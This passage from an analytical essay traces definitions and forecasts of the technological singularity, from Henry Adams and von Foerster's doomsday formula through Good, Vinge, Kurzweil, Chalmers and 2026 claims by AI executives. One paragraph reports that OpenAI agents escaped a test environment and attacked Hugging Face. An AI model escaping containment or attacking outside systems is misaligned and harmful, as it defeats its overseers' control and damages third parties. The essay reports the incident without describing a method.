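His way of combining the dates may have done so. Modis sorted them into time buckets that get longer the further back they go, and he chose the sizes so that each bucket would receive one cluster. With one milestone per bucket, the milestones get closer together towards the present. He chose the buckets after looking at the dates, which were already crowded at the recent end, so he did not create the pattern from nothing. But the procedure would have smoothed it considerably.

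There is a better argument from independence in Korotayev (2018), *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow at about the time when Modis was working in Geneva. Neither knew of the other, and they had no sources in common. Korotayev turned each wait into a rate, in milestones per year, and fitted a curve to each list:

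- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Both curves are hyperbolas, and Korotayev notes that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern exponential. Each curve accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variation. Korotayev had doubted the exercise, but the match persuaded him that a real law has governed change on Earth for four billion years.

The two lists are much less alike in the events they include. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and most do not correspond. If the milestones marked real bursts of change, their dates should match. Instead, the lists share only a similar spacing, which is what a shared habit of making lists would produce. For the imaginary historians, each wait is half the distance to the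 present, so the rate is 2 divided by that distance, which is almost exactly the formula that Korotayev found.

The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds. The time from one event to the next cannot be longer than the time from the first event to the present, and the events on Modis's list range from five years to ten billion years before the present. Any list with a few events at every timescale will stay fairly close to the diagonal.

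The end date is the only feature that simple forgetting does not explain, since both lists date from the early 2000s and the curves end a quarter of a century later. But the date depends on very few data points. Putting the last three gaps between milestones on Modis's list into Korotayev's formula one at a time gives end dates of 2032, 2003 and 2042. Panov used a different technique on his own list and got 2004.

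Comparing lists written in different centuries would be a fairer test, but neither Modis nor Korotayev ran it. According to Korotayev's formula, the nineteenth century should contain only about one milestone. If scholars writing in 1900 listed four or five from that century, as the imaginary historian did, the crowding of recent milestones must come from memory.

### Opposite forecasts from one list

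Modis and Kurzweil used the same milestones and reached opposite conclusions. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one added is inversely proportional to that time. Nobody measured complexity separately, so his complexity curve just replots the milestone dates.

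Modis fitted two curves to the milestone data. In the exponential, each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before, so the wait between milestones keeps halving and all remaining milestones arrive before 2026. In the logistic, the rate of change peaks around 1990 and then declines, with the next milestones due around 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis put his confidence in the logistic at 70 per cent and in the exponential at 30 per cent, and warned that these figures left out several sources of error. The data alone favoured a slowdown only mildly, and he relied partly on common sense, since the exponential implied that milestones would soon arrive every few days.

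The exponential curve predicted five new milestones by 2021. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none had appeared. That was his own judgment, and someone defending the exponential could have counted the smartphone or gene editing. But the curve also predicts that milestones will arrive almost continuously by 2026, which even a generous choice of milestones cannot match, so this version of the singularity claim has failed.

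The logistic forecast also missed a milestone's date. Modis now counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than his revised forecast of 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits a new logistic curve that peaks at about the present and puts the next milestone in 2050–2052. With AI included, the last four waits between milestones are about 125, 50, 45 and 28 years, so the waits are still getting shorter and the forecast slowdown has not appeared.

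Modis takes the memory objection seriously and raised it himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed. He answers that the most important milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period short enough for people to remember well. This reduces the problem of forgetting, but people can still overrate what has just happened, and his newest milestone was two years old when he added it. One of the four main lists behind the 2025 study came from ChatGPT, which learned its history from human writing, so that list is hardly independent evidence.

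Korotayev also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason. He interprets the singularity of 2027–2029 as an inflection point, around which a long acceleration gives way to deceleration. He reasons by analogy with world population, which followed a similar hyperbola for centuries but left it in the early 1970s, decades before the curve would have reached infinity. He believes the wider slowdown has also begun early.

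Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) point out in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution* that the number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones only the rate of arrival does. Each time the years left before the singularity shrink by a factor of ten, the population hyperbola rises tenfold, but Modis's list gains only four or five entries. The two processes need different explanations, so the slowdown in one is weak evidence about the other.

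Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism that could make milestones accelerate. If new things arise by combining old ones, each addition roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, and the rate of invention can rise hyperbolically. Selective memory would produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the lists which is responsible. The number of American patents, which a government office records at the time, has grown exponentially since about 1860, not hyperbolically.

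### Lists that show a decline

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a list to argue that innovation had been declining for over a century. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took more than 7,000 events from a reference history of science and technology and divided the count for each period by the world's population. Innovation per head peaked in 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to about its level in 1600. Huebner thought that technology was about 85 per cent of the way to an economic limit.

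Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and could not be used to measure innovation. That objection applies equally to his own chart. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where users and historians don't notice it.

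Huebner also divides by population, which can make innovation appear to decline. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000, so a reference book with the same number of entries for every decade would show innovation per head falling by nearly three-quarters over the century, even if the number stayed the same only because space was limited. A real fall per head is also compatible with a rising total. Huebner's figures are better evidence that inventions have not kept pace with population than that technology is slowing down.

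In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compares his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, computers and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrial countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill. This is another personal list, and one reader answered it with dozens of changes since 1957, from pacemakers to the Web. Still, Nordmann's comparison deserves more weight than a list that favours recent events, because he found more change in the earlier lifetime even though memory ought to be biased towards the recent past.

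Nordmann also argues that even a real acceleration would not justify extrapolating it. His example is devices that let people control a computer with their brain signals, which carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, a limit that the extrapolation ignored. The forecast did miss its date, but by less than he might have expected. In 2023 two American teams used implanted electrodes to let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The patients simply tried to speak, and software trained on their brain signals identified the words. Kurzweil's law relies on changes of method like this one, but no one could have predicted this one from the figures for 2002 and 2006.

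## Settling which definition of singularity is meant

Korotayev and Kurzweil both predict when the singularity will happen, but they use the word for different events. Korotayev means an inflection point in 2027–2029, after which technological growth begins to level off, while Kurzweil means an event in 2045 that follows decades of further acceleration. If growth began to level off in 2028, Korotayev would be right and Kurzweil wrong.

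### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Ulam's 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, has one sentence about a conversation between them. They had discussed accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam doesn't mention intelligent machines. Of all the definitions, this one suits the continuity claim best, because every technology that changed how people live counts towards it, including the telegraph. It is also so loose that someone could say, as Shalizi does, that the singularity has already happened, because human affairs as people knew them in 1800 did not continue.

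The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

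Good's argument uses only one of those intellectual activities, machine design. A machine that was better than any engineer at designing its successor would start the process just as well even if it were bad at law and poetry. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine as he defined it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave this idea the name "singularity" in a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*. He made it famous ten years later with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. It lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

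- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge calls the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world. He compares it to the appearance of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could test ideas even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Vinge noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and he disagreed. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technology that society would never properly absorb.

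Vinge wrote in his abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. No machine at that point surpassed people in general intelligence. But Vinge had predicted only the means to create one, and someone could argue that the chips and the basic methods already existed. He also said, more cautiously, that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

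Vinge also described what the world would look like if there were never going to be a singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Clock speeds did stall around 2004, but the cause was heat, and the stall turned out to be a poor guide to the future of AI.

The telegraph is relevant to the routes to the singularity that run through networks and interfaces. Vinge writes that every improvement in people's ability to get and share information is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He thought the internet might bring on the singularity first. On that view, Morse's line was a very small step toward the singularity, and the continuity and singularity claims describe one process. If computers reach the singularity by themselves, the telegraph is only one of their distant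 precursors.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives Kurzweil's different definition: a future period in which change is so rapid and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He expected the computing power built each year to match all living human brains by the early 2030s, but wrote that this would not yet be the singularity. That would require about a billion times as much, which he expected by 2045. A single machine that could outthink everybody would meet Vinge's definition but not Kurzweil's. Kahn's *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) treats the merging of people with machines as Kurzweil's own addition, although Vinge's list of routes already suggested it.

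### Three schools that disagree

Yudkowsky (2007) complains that writers conflate different ideas of the singularity. He distinguishes three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
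| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the past | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being as smart as those minds | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, they disagree about a forecast that extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school considers the forecast worthless because nobody can know what such minds would do. The intelligence-explosion school thinks it predicts progress that is too slow, because the researchers improving the chips would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

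Kurzweil's dates run into this difficulty because the sixteen years between human-level AI and his singularity fall in the period when the other two schools expect his curve to fail. Vinge also gave dates, but his position is consistent because he extrapolated only as far as the arrival of superhuman intelligence and offered only analogies for what came next.

The strong event-horizon claim goes too far, though, because some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them, at least when a machine's goal is known. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim by saying that to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as it does. But a beginner who can't guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

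The intelligence-explosion school has the most exact condition. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. For an explosion, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14,000. A small difference in how hard the next improvement is to find therefore determines whether the process explodes or ends after a modest gain.

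### Nine meanings and how to test them

Sandberg's list of nine meanings is finer-grained. He names supporters for most of them but doesn't explain how to recognise a singularity in each sense, so the last column gives a suggested test.

| Meaning | What it says | Associated with | What would count as its having happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart | Growth at a steady or rising percentage rate in many technologies and in the economy |
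| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake | Development times that fall because engineers use the previous generation of tools |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Several generations of AI, each designed mainly by the one before, with gains that do not shrink |
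| Superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence | Singularity Institute | A system that outperforms the best people at practically every intellectual task |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge | Well-informed forecasters who used to beat simple guesses no longer do |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Institutions run by people lose their central role to something else, and do not regain it |
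| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | A crisis after which growth follows a lastingly different pattern |
| Inflection point | Growth follows a logistic curve and passes its midpoint | Modis | Yearly gains that peak and then fall for decades |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Almost nobody | Nothing, since no instrument can record an infinite rate |

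Some of these tests are far too easy to pass. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so technology has been improving itself since well before anyone wrote about a singularity. Sandberg also counts plain exponential growth as accelerating change. By that standard, the singularity in computing began in the 1940s at the latest, and 2026 does not differ from the decades before it.

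If the singularity is defined as the inflection point of a logistic curve, nobody can recognise it until long afterwards. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate also falls from the start, so if Modis's curve describes technology, then technology was never accelerating in the strict sense. Yudkowsky objects that no argument supports this definition and nothing follows from it. He was criticising an old list of frequently asked questions by the Extropians, a futurist group. His objection is less fair to Modis and Korotayev, who give reasons for expecting a slowdown.

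An intelligence explosion and superintelligence are easy to confuse, but either could occur without the other. Human researchers could build superintelligence through decades of steady work, without a feedback loop of AI improving itself. Such a loop could also start and then run out of improvements before AI got far beyond human ability.

Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply to the whole list. A singularity might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or it might involve the whole economy. It might also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A slow, economy-wide singularity might resemble the Industrial Revolution, while a fast local one might be over before most people had heard of it.

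### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

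1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity. Vinge thought bans would not work, because the military and economic advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

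Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the claim that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. His second argument is that evolution produced intelligence, so a similar artificial process should be able to do so too. He later gave this argument a smaller role. Evolution might need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and our own existence wouldn't show otherwise, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to consider the question.

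People can probably get from AI to AI+, meaning AI past the human level, if they build the AI with a method they can extend, such as a learning program that improves with more data or a better design. Emulating a brain would not be enough on its own, because a perfect copy would only be as clever as the original.

The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on the one before.

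Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, the process Solomonoff described, in which faster machines design still faster ones in less and less time. Suppose each generation takes two years of a machine's own thinking time and produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, in less than four calendar years, the machines are about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. The same gain in intelligence would take twenty years if speed stayed constant. If only speed increased, the result would be the original mind running very fast. Vinge doubted that this would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

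The most important objection comes from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who pointed out that intelligence can keep increasing forever without passing a limit, for example if each generation gains half as much as the one before. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his definitions already exclude this because they require each generation to gain at least a fixed minimum.

That answers McDermott's point about logic but not the substance of his objection. Because Chalmers builds the minimum gain into the definitions, his argument depends entirely on the premise that such generations will follow one another, as he more or less concedes. The proportionality thesis would have to be true of real research, where each improvement may also make the next one harder to find, and philosophy can't settle whether it is.

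Another objection concerns measurement. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give a talk on the subject, complained in an article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by assuming, as he admits, that there is a single scale of intelligence that covers people, mice and machines. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale people devised would be biased towards human abilities, Chalmers replied that it would still measure something people care about.

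Recent AI has made this problem more practical. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems in mathematics. That is far beyond the average human and beyond nearly every mathematician. Whether AI+ has arrived depends on how much weight mathematics gets relative to everything else intelligent people do, which Chalmers's definitions don't specify.

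Other critics denied that a simulated brain would have a mind. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to have one, because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. A machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add 90 points in three hundred years, which might be enough for AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

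The journal that published the article printed 26 commentaries on it. By Chalmers's count, about four thought a singularity likely, about eleven leaned that way, three were mildly sceptical and seven flatly rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with the premises in detail. The contributors were not a random sample. Chalmers himself said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

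### Why nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. As x approaches zero from above, 1/x rises steadily and predictably. But near an *essential* singularity, the term Ulam used, a function takes almost every possible value, however close you get to the point. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians and certainly knew the term, but we can't tell from one remembered sentence whether they meant it technically. If they did, the image suits Vinge's unpredictable future better than Kurzweil's rising curve.

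The comparison with physics came from Vinge, whose 1983 article likened the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Einstein's equations give an infinite density there, which most physicists take to mean that the theory has broken down. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole, and nothing inside it, not even light, can get out. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and in Einstein's theory an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Writers who use the horizon as their metaphor mean a limit to what people can foresee, or a point of no return, and neither requires infinite progress.

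Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense refers to ever faster change with unpredictable consequences. The core sense, which he uses throughout, refers to an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, which he accepts that physics rules out. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. If the speed doublings in his example stopped after ten generations, the machines would still be a thousand times as fast as people.

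Sandberg describes growth theorists who choose their equations specifically to prevent an explosion, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. This rules out too much, because an equation that goes to infinity in 2050 might still be accurate until 2045, by which time growth would already be enormous.

### Who says it has begun

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* mixes several of these definitions. It opens with Vinge's metaphor, saying that humanity is "past the event horizon". But Altman then predicts that robots will do real-world tasks in 2027 and that people will still swim in lakes in the 2030s. Such predictions would be odd if the future had become unpredictable. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That fits Altman's description of the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement",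 though he admits that no system is yet rewriting its own code unaided. The essay ends up closest to accelerating change and self-improving technology, the two easiest tests in the table. Altman also calls progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential looks that way from every point on it, so no particular point on the curve marks an event horizon.

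In July 2026 Altman dropped the metaphor and said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, on Altman's gradual view, each new AI ability may count as a further sign. That would make his claim hard to test. Elon Musk said much the same in January and again in July but did not define the term, so we cannot tell which meaning he had in mind.

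The interview came out just after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove a singularity, because the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's standard is close to Sandberg's phase transition. It is stricter than Good's in one respect, since a perfectly obedient machine could design its own successor and start an intelligence explosion.

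Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they also called the term "fuzzy". According to Kahn, the company's evidence is commercial: new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These large changes are at most evidence of accelerating change, and one exceptional year does not establish a trend. A separate analysis of census data found that one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat, so part of the boom may be people starting businesses without hiring anyone.

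The clearest definition comes from a lecture by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that it began this year. He quotes Vinge in support, but his definition is closer to von Neumann's idea because it depends on the pace of progress rather than on superhuman intelligence.

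Mathematics now comes close to meeting that definition. Kahn writes that people will need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's proofs. Previously, specialists could usually keep up with the famous problems in their own field, even though nobody could read all of mathematics. Clark expects science as a whole to speed up in "the coming years", so he has good evidence that a cause exists but much less evidence that the speed-up has begun. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious when he spoke of being "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that it has not yet arrived.

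Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis all lead companies that build AI, and Stripe earns fees from the new businesses it describes. They have reasons to make this period sound important, but they also see unreleased models and internal figures before anyone else. Clark acknowledges this conflict of interest, calling himself both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it.

Some researchers have replaced the word "singularity" with narrower terms that are easier to test. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by what the AI has to improve. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to speed up chip manufacturing as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so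 the three would run at very different speeds. If software improvements alone were too weak to sustain an explosion, a slower one could still follow once AI was designing the chips.

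## Calculating a date for the singularity: the forecasts for 1921 and 2026

Most proposed dates for a singularity are still in the future, but two older ones have passed, and both forecasts failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Adams had very little data, whereas the Illinois formula matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent.

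### Coal and the ten-year doubling

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams recalls that before he was six he had seen four impossible things become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph. He used coal to measure the change that followed, because nineteenth-century society measured its own progress in coal.

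Adams roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise, but he thought that by 1900 each ton was giving three to four times the power it had given sixty years earlier, so the tonnage had to grow only 16 to 21 times. Modern estimates by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil show coal use growing about sixteenfold over those sixty years, so Adams's figure was quite good.

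His check on it was weaker. Adams started with the 30,000 horsepower of an Atlantic passenger steamer in 1905, halved it for every ten years back to 1835, and got 234, which he considered accurate enough. The arithmetic is right, but testing the rule requires comparing the result with a real ship. The *Great Western*, one of the first steamships built for the Atlantic, had engines of about 750 horsepower in 1838, when Adams's rule gives about 290. From that ship to the liners of 1905, power doubled every twelve or thirteen years.

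Despite Adams's title, a constant ten-year doubling is not acceleration in the strict sense. He did suppose that doublings had taken longer in earlier centuries, perhaps 25 or 50 years each in the eighteenth, but admitted that he had no measurements and had chosen those numbers for convenience.

He also projected the trend forwards, and expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. His rule implies 4,096 times as much useful power in 2020 as in 1900. Coal production has grown only about tenfold since 1900, and total energy use about fifteenfold. More efficient machines cannot make up the difference, because the best steam engines of 1900 already turned about a tenth of the coal's energy into work.

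### Phases that shrink by square roots

The 1921 date comes from a later essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". Adams finished it in January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Adams's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and suggested that human thought also passes suddenly from one phase to another.

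Adams looked for a physical law that would give the timing. He first tried an analogy with the comet that swung round the sun in 1843. On that analogy, thought had already passed its closest point to the sun and would begin to slow down. He rejected the analogy because the comet accelerated far too gradually. Society's forces, he wrote, had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, and their speed, measured by telegraphy, "approached infinity". The telegraph was a poor example for a forecast because its signals could get very little faster.

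Adams took his "law of squares" from electricity. Under this law, thought in each phase moves at the square of its average speed in the phase before, and the phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The Religious Phase lasted 90,000 years. The Mechanical Phase, which began around 1600 with Galileo, Francis Bacon and Descartes, lasted 300. An Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase would follow, the second named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then believed carried light. The final date depends on when the Mechanical Phase ended, which Adams was unsure about.

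| End of the Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1870, when the dynamo came into use | 16 years, to 1886 | 4 years, to 1890 |
| 1900 | 17 years, to 1917 | 4 years, to 1921 |
| 2000 | 20 years, to 2020 | 4½ years, to about 2025 |

Adams gives the dates in the last two rows himself. The first row applies his rule to a boundary he considered but did not use, which would have put the limit of thought nineteen years before he wrote the essay. He called the difference between the last two rows "negligible", which is true of the length of the last phase, but its date moves by a century.

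A worse fault of the rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years if the calculation uses years, but if it treats the same period as 3 centuries, the result is about 1.7 centuries, or 170 years.

| Unit used | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
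| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

Nothing in history makes the year the right unit, so the forecast for 1921 has no basis even if Adams was right about the phases. The formula also does not end in 1921. Taking more square roots gives phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, which approach one year but never fall below it. The series therefore has no finite-time singularity. Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase because he thought it would bring the mind to the limit of its possibilities.

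He also left open what the limit would look like. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had expected, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. A forecast that allows both outcomes is hard to refute. Still, 1921 was a poor date for a limit in physics, because quantum mechanics arrived about four years later. By then most physicists had given up the ether.

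Henry Adams left it to physicists to find the right formula, and told them to try other values if his did not fit the facts. His brother Brooks thought he was intensely serious about his philosophy, but was never sure how far Henry believed his own paradoxes.

### Why people who communicate might multiply faster

The Illinois forecast was based on data and a mechanism for population growth. If the growth rate per head, births minus deaths, stays constant, a population grows exponentially. Biologists usually expect this rate to fall as crowding increases, which produces a logistic curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles roughly follow one.

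Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the opposite for human beings. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and if the coalitions become strong enough, humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it can reduce more dangers and improve living conditions. The growth rate then rises with the number of people. (The economist Michael Kremer later built an economic model of the same feedback.)

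The three researchers, who worked in the university's department of electrical engineering, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost a simple hyperbola. The growth rate is nearly proportional to the population: about 0.5 per cent a year with one billion people, 1.1 per cent with two billion and 2.1 per cent with four billion. As on any hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the time left. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445 instead of roughly 0.50, but its own equations give the larger number.)

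This mechanism would support the continuity claim, since it makes communication the cause of acceleration, but the paper never measures communication. It also uses a single curve with fixed parameters for the whole period, so the telegraph makes no visible difference to the curve. If faster messages had strengthened the human coalition, the population should have grown faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier curve predicts.

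The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, points out in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but von Foerster's paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the second decimal place is meaningless.

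The researchers took the approximate date more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that they themselves had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is right in years, since 69 years is about 4 per cent of two millennia, but it is very misleading when measured in doublings. The formula has the population doubling fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

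The researchers showed that the formula also gives absurd results when extended into the past. It puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### What happened to the formula

The formula predicted population well for several decades. The table compares its predictions with the United Nations' population estimates and gives the average annual growth over the decade after each date.

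| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth in the next decade, formula | Growth in the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 9.3% | 1.2% |
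| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | – | – |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the "doomsday" formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. At about that time, the population it predicted, which had been lower than the actual population, became higher.

The formula's failure shows up much sooner in growth rates than in population totals, so anyone testing a curve of this kind should look at the growth rate first. A hyperbola's percentage growth rate can only rise, but Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s. By the 1980s it was clearly below the formula's rate. The total stayed close to the formula's prediction for another decade because it still included the unusually fast growth of the 1960s.

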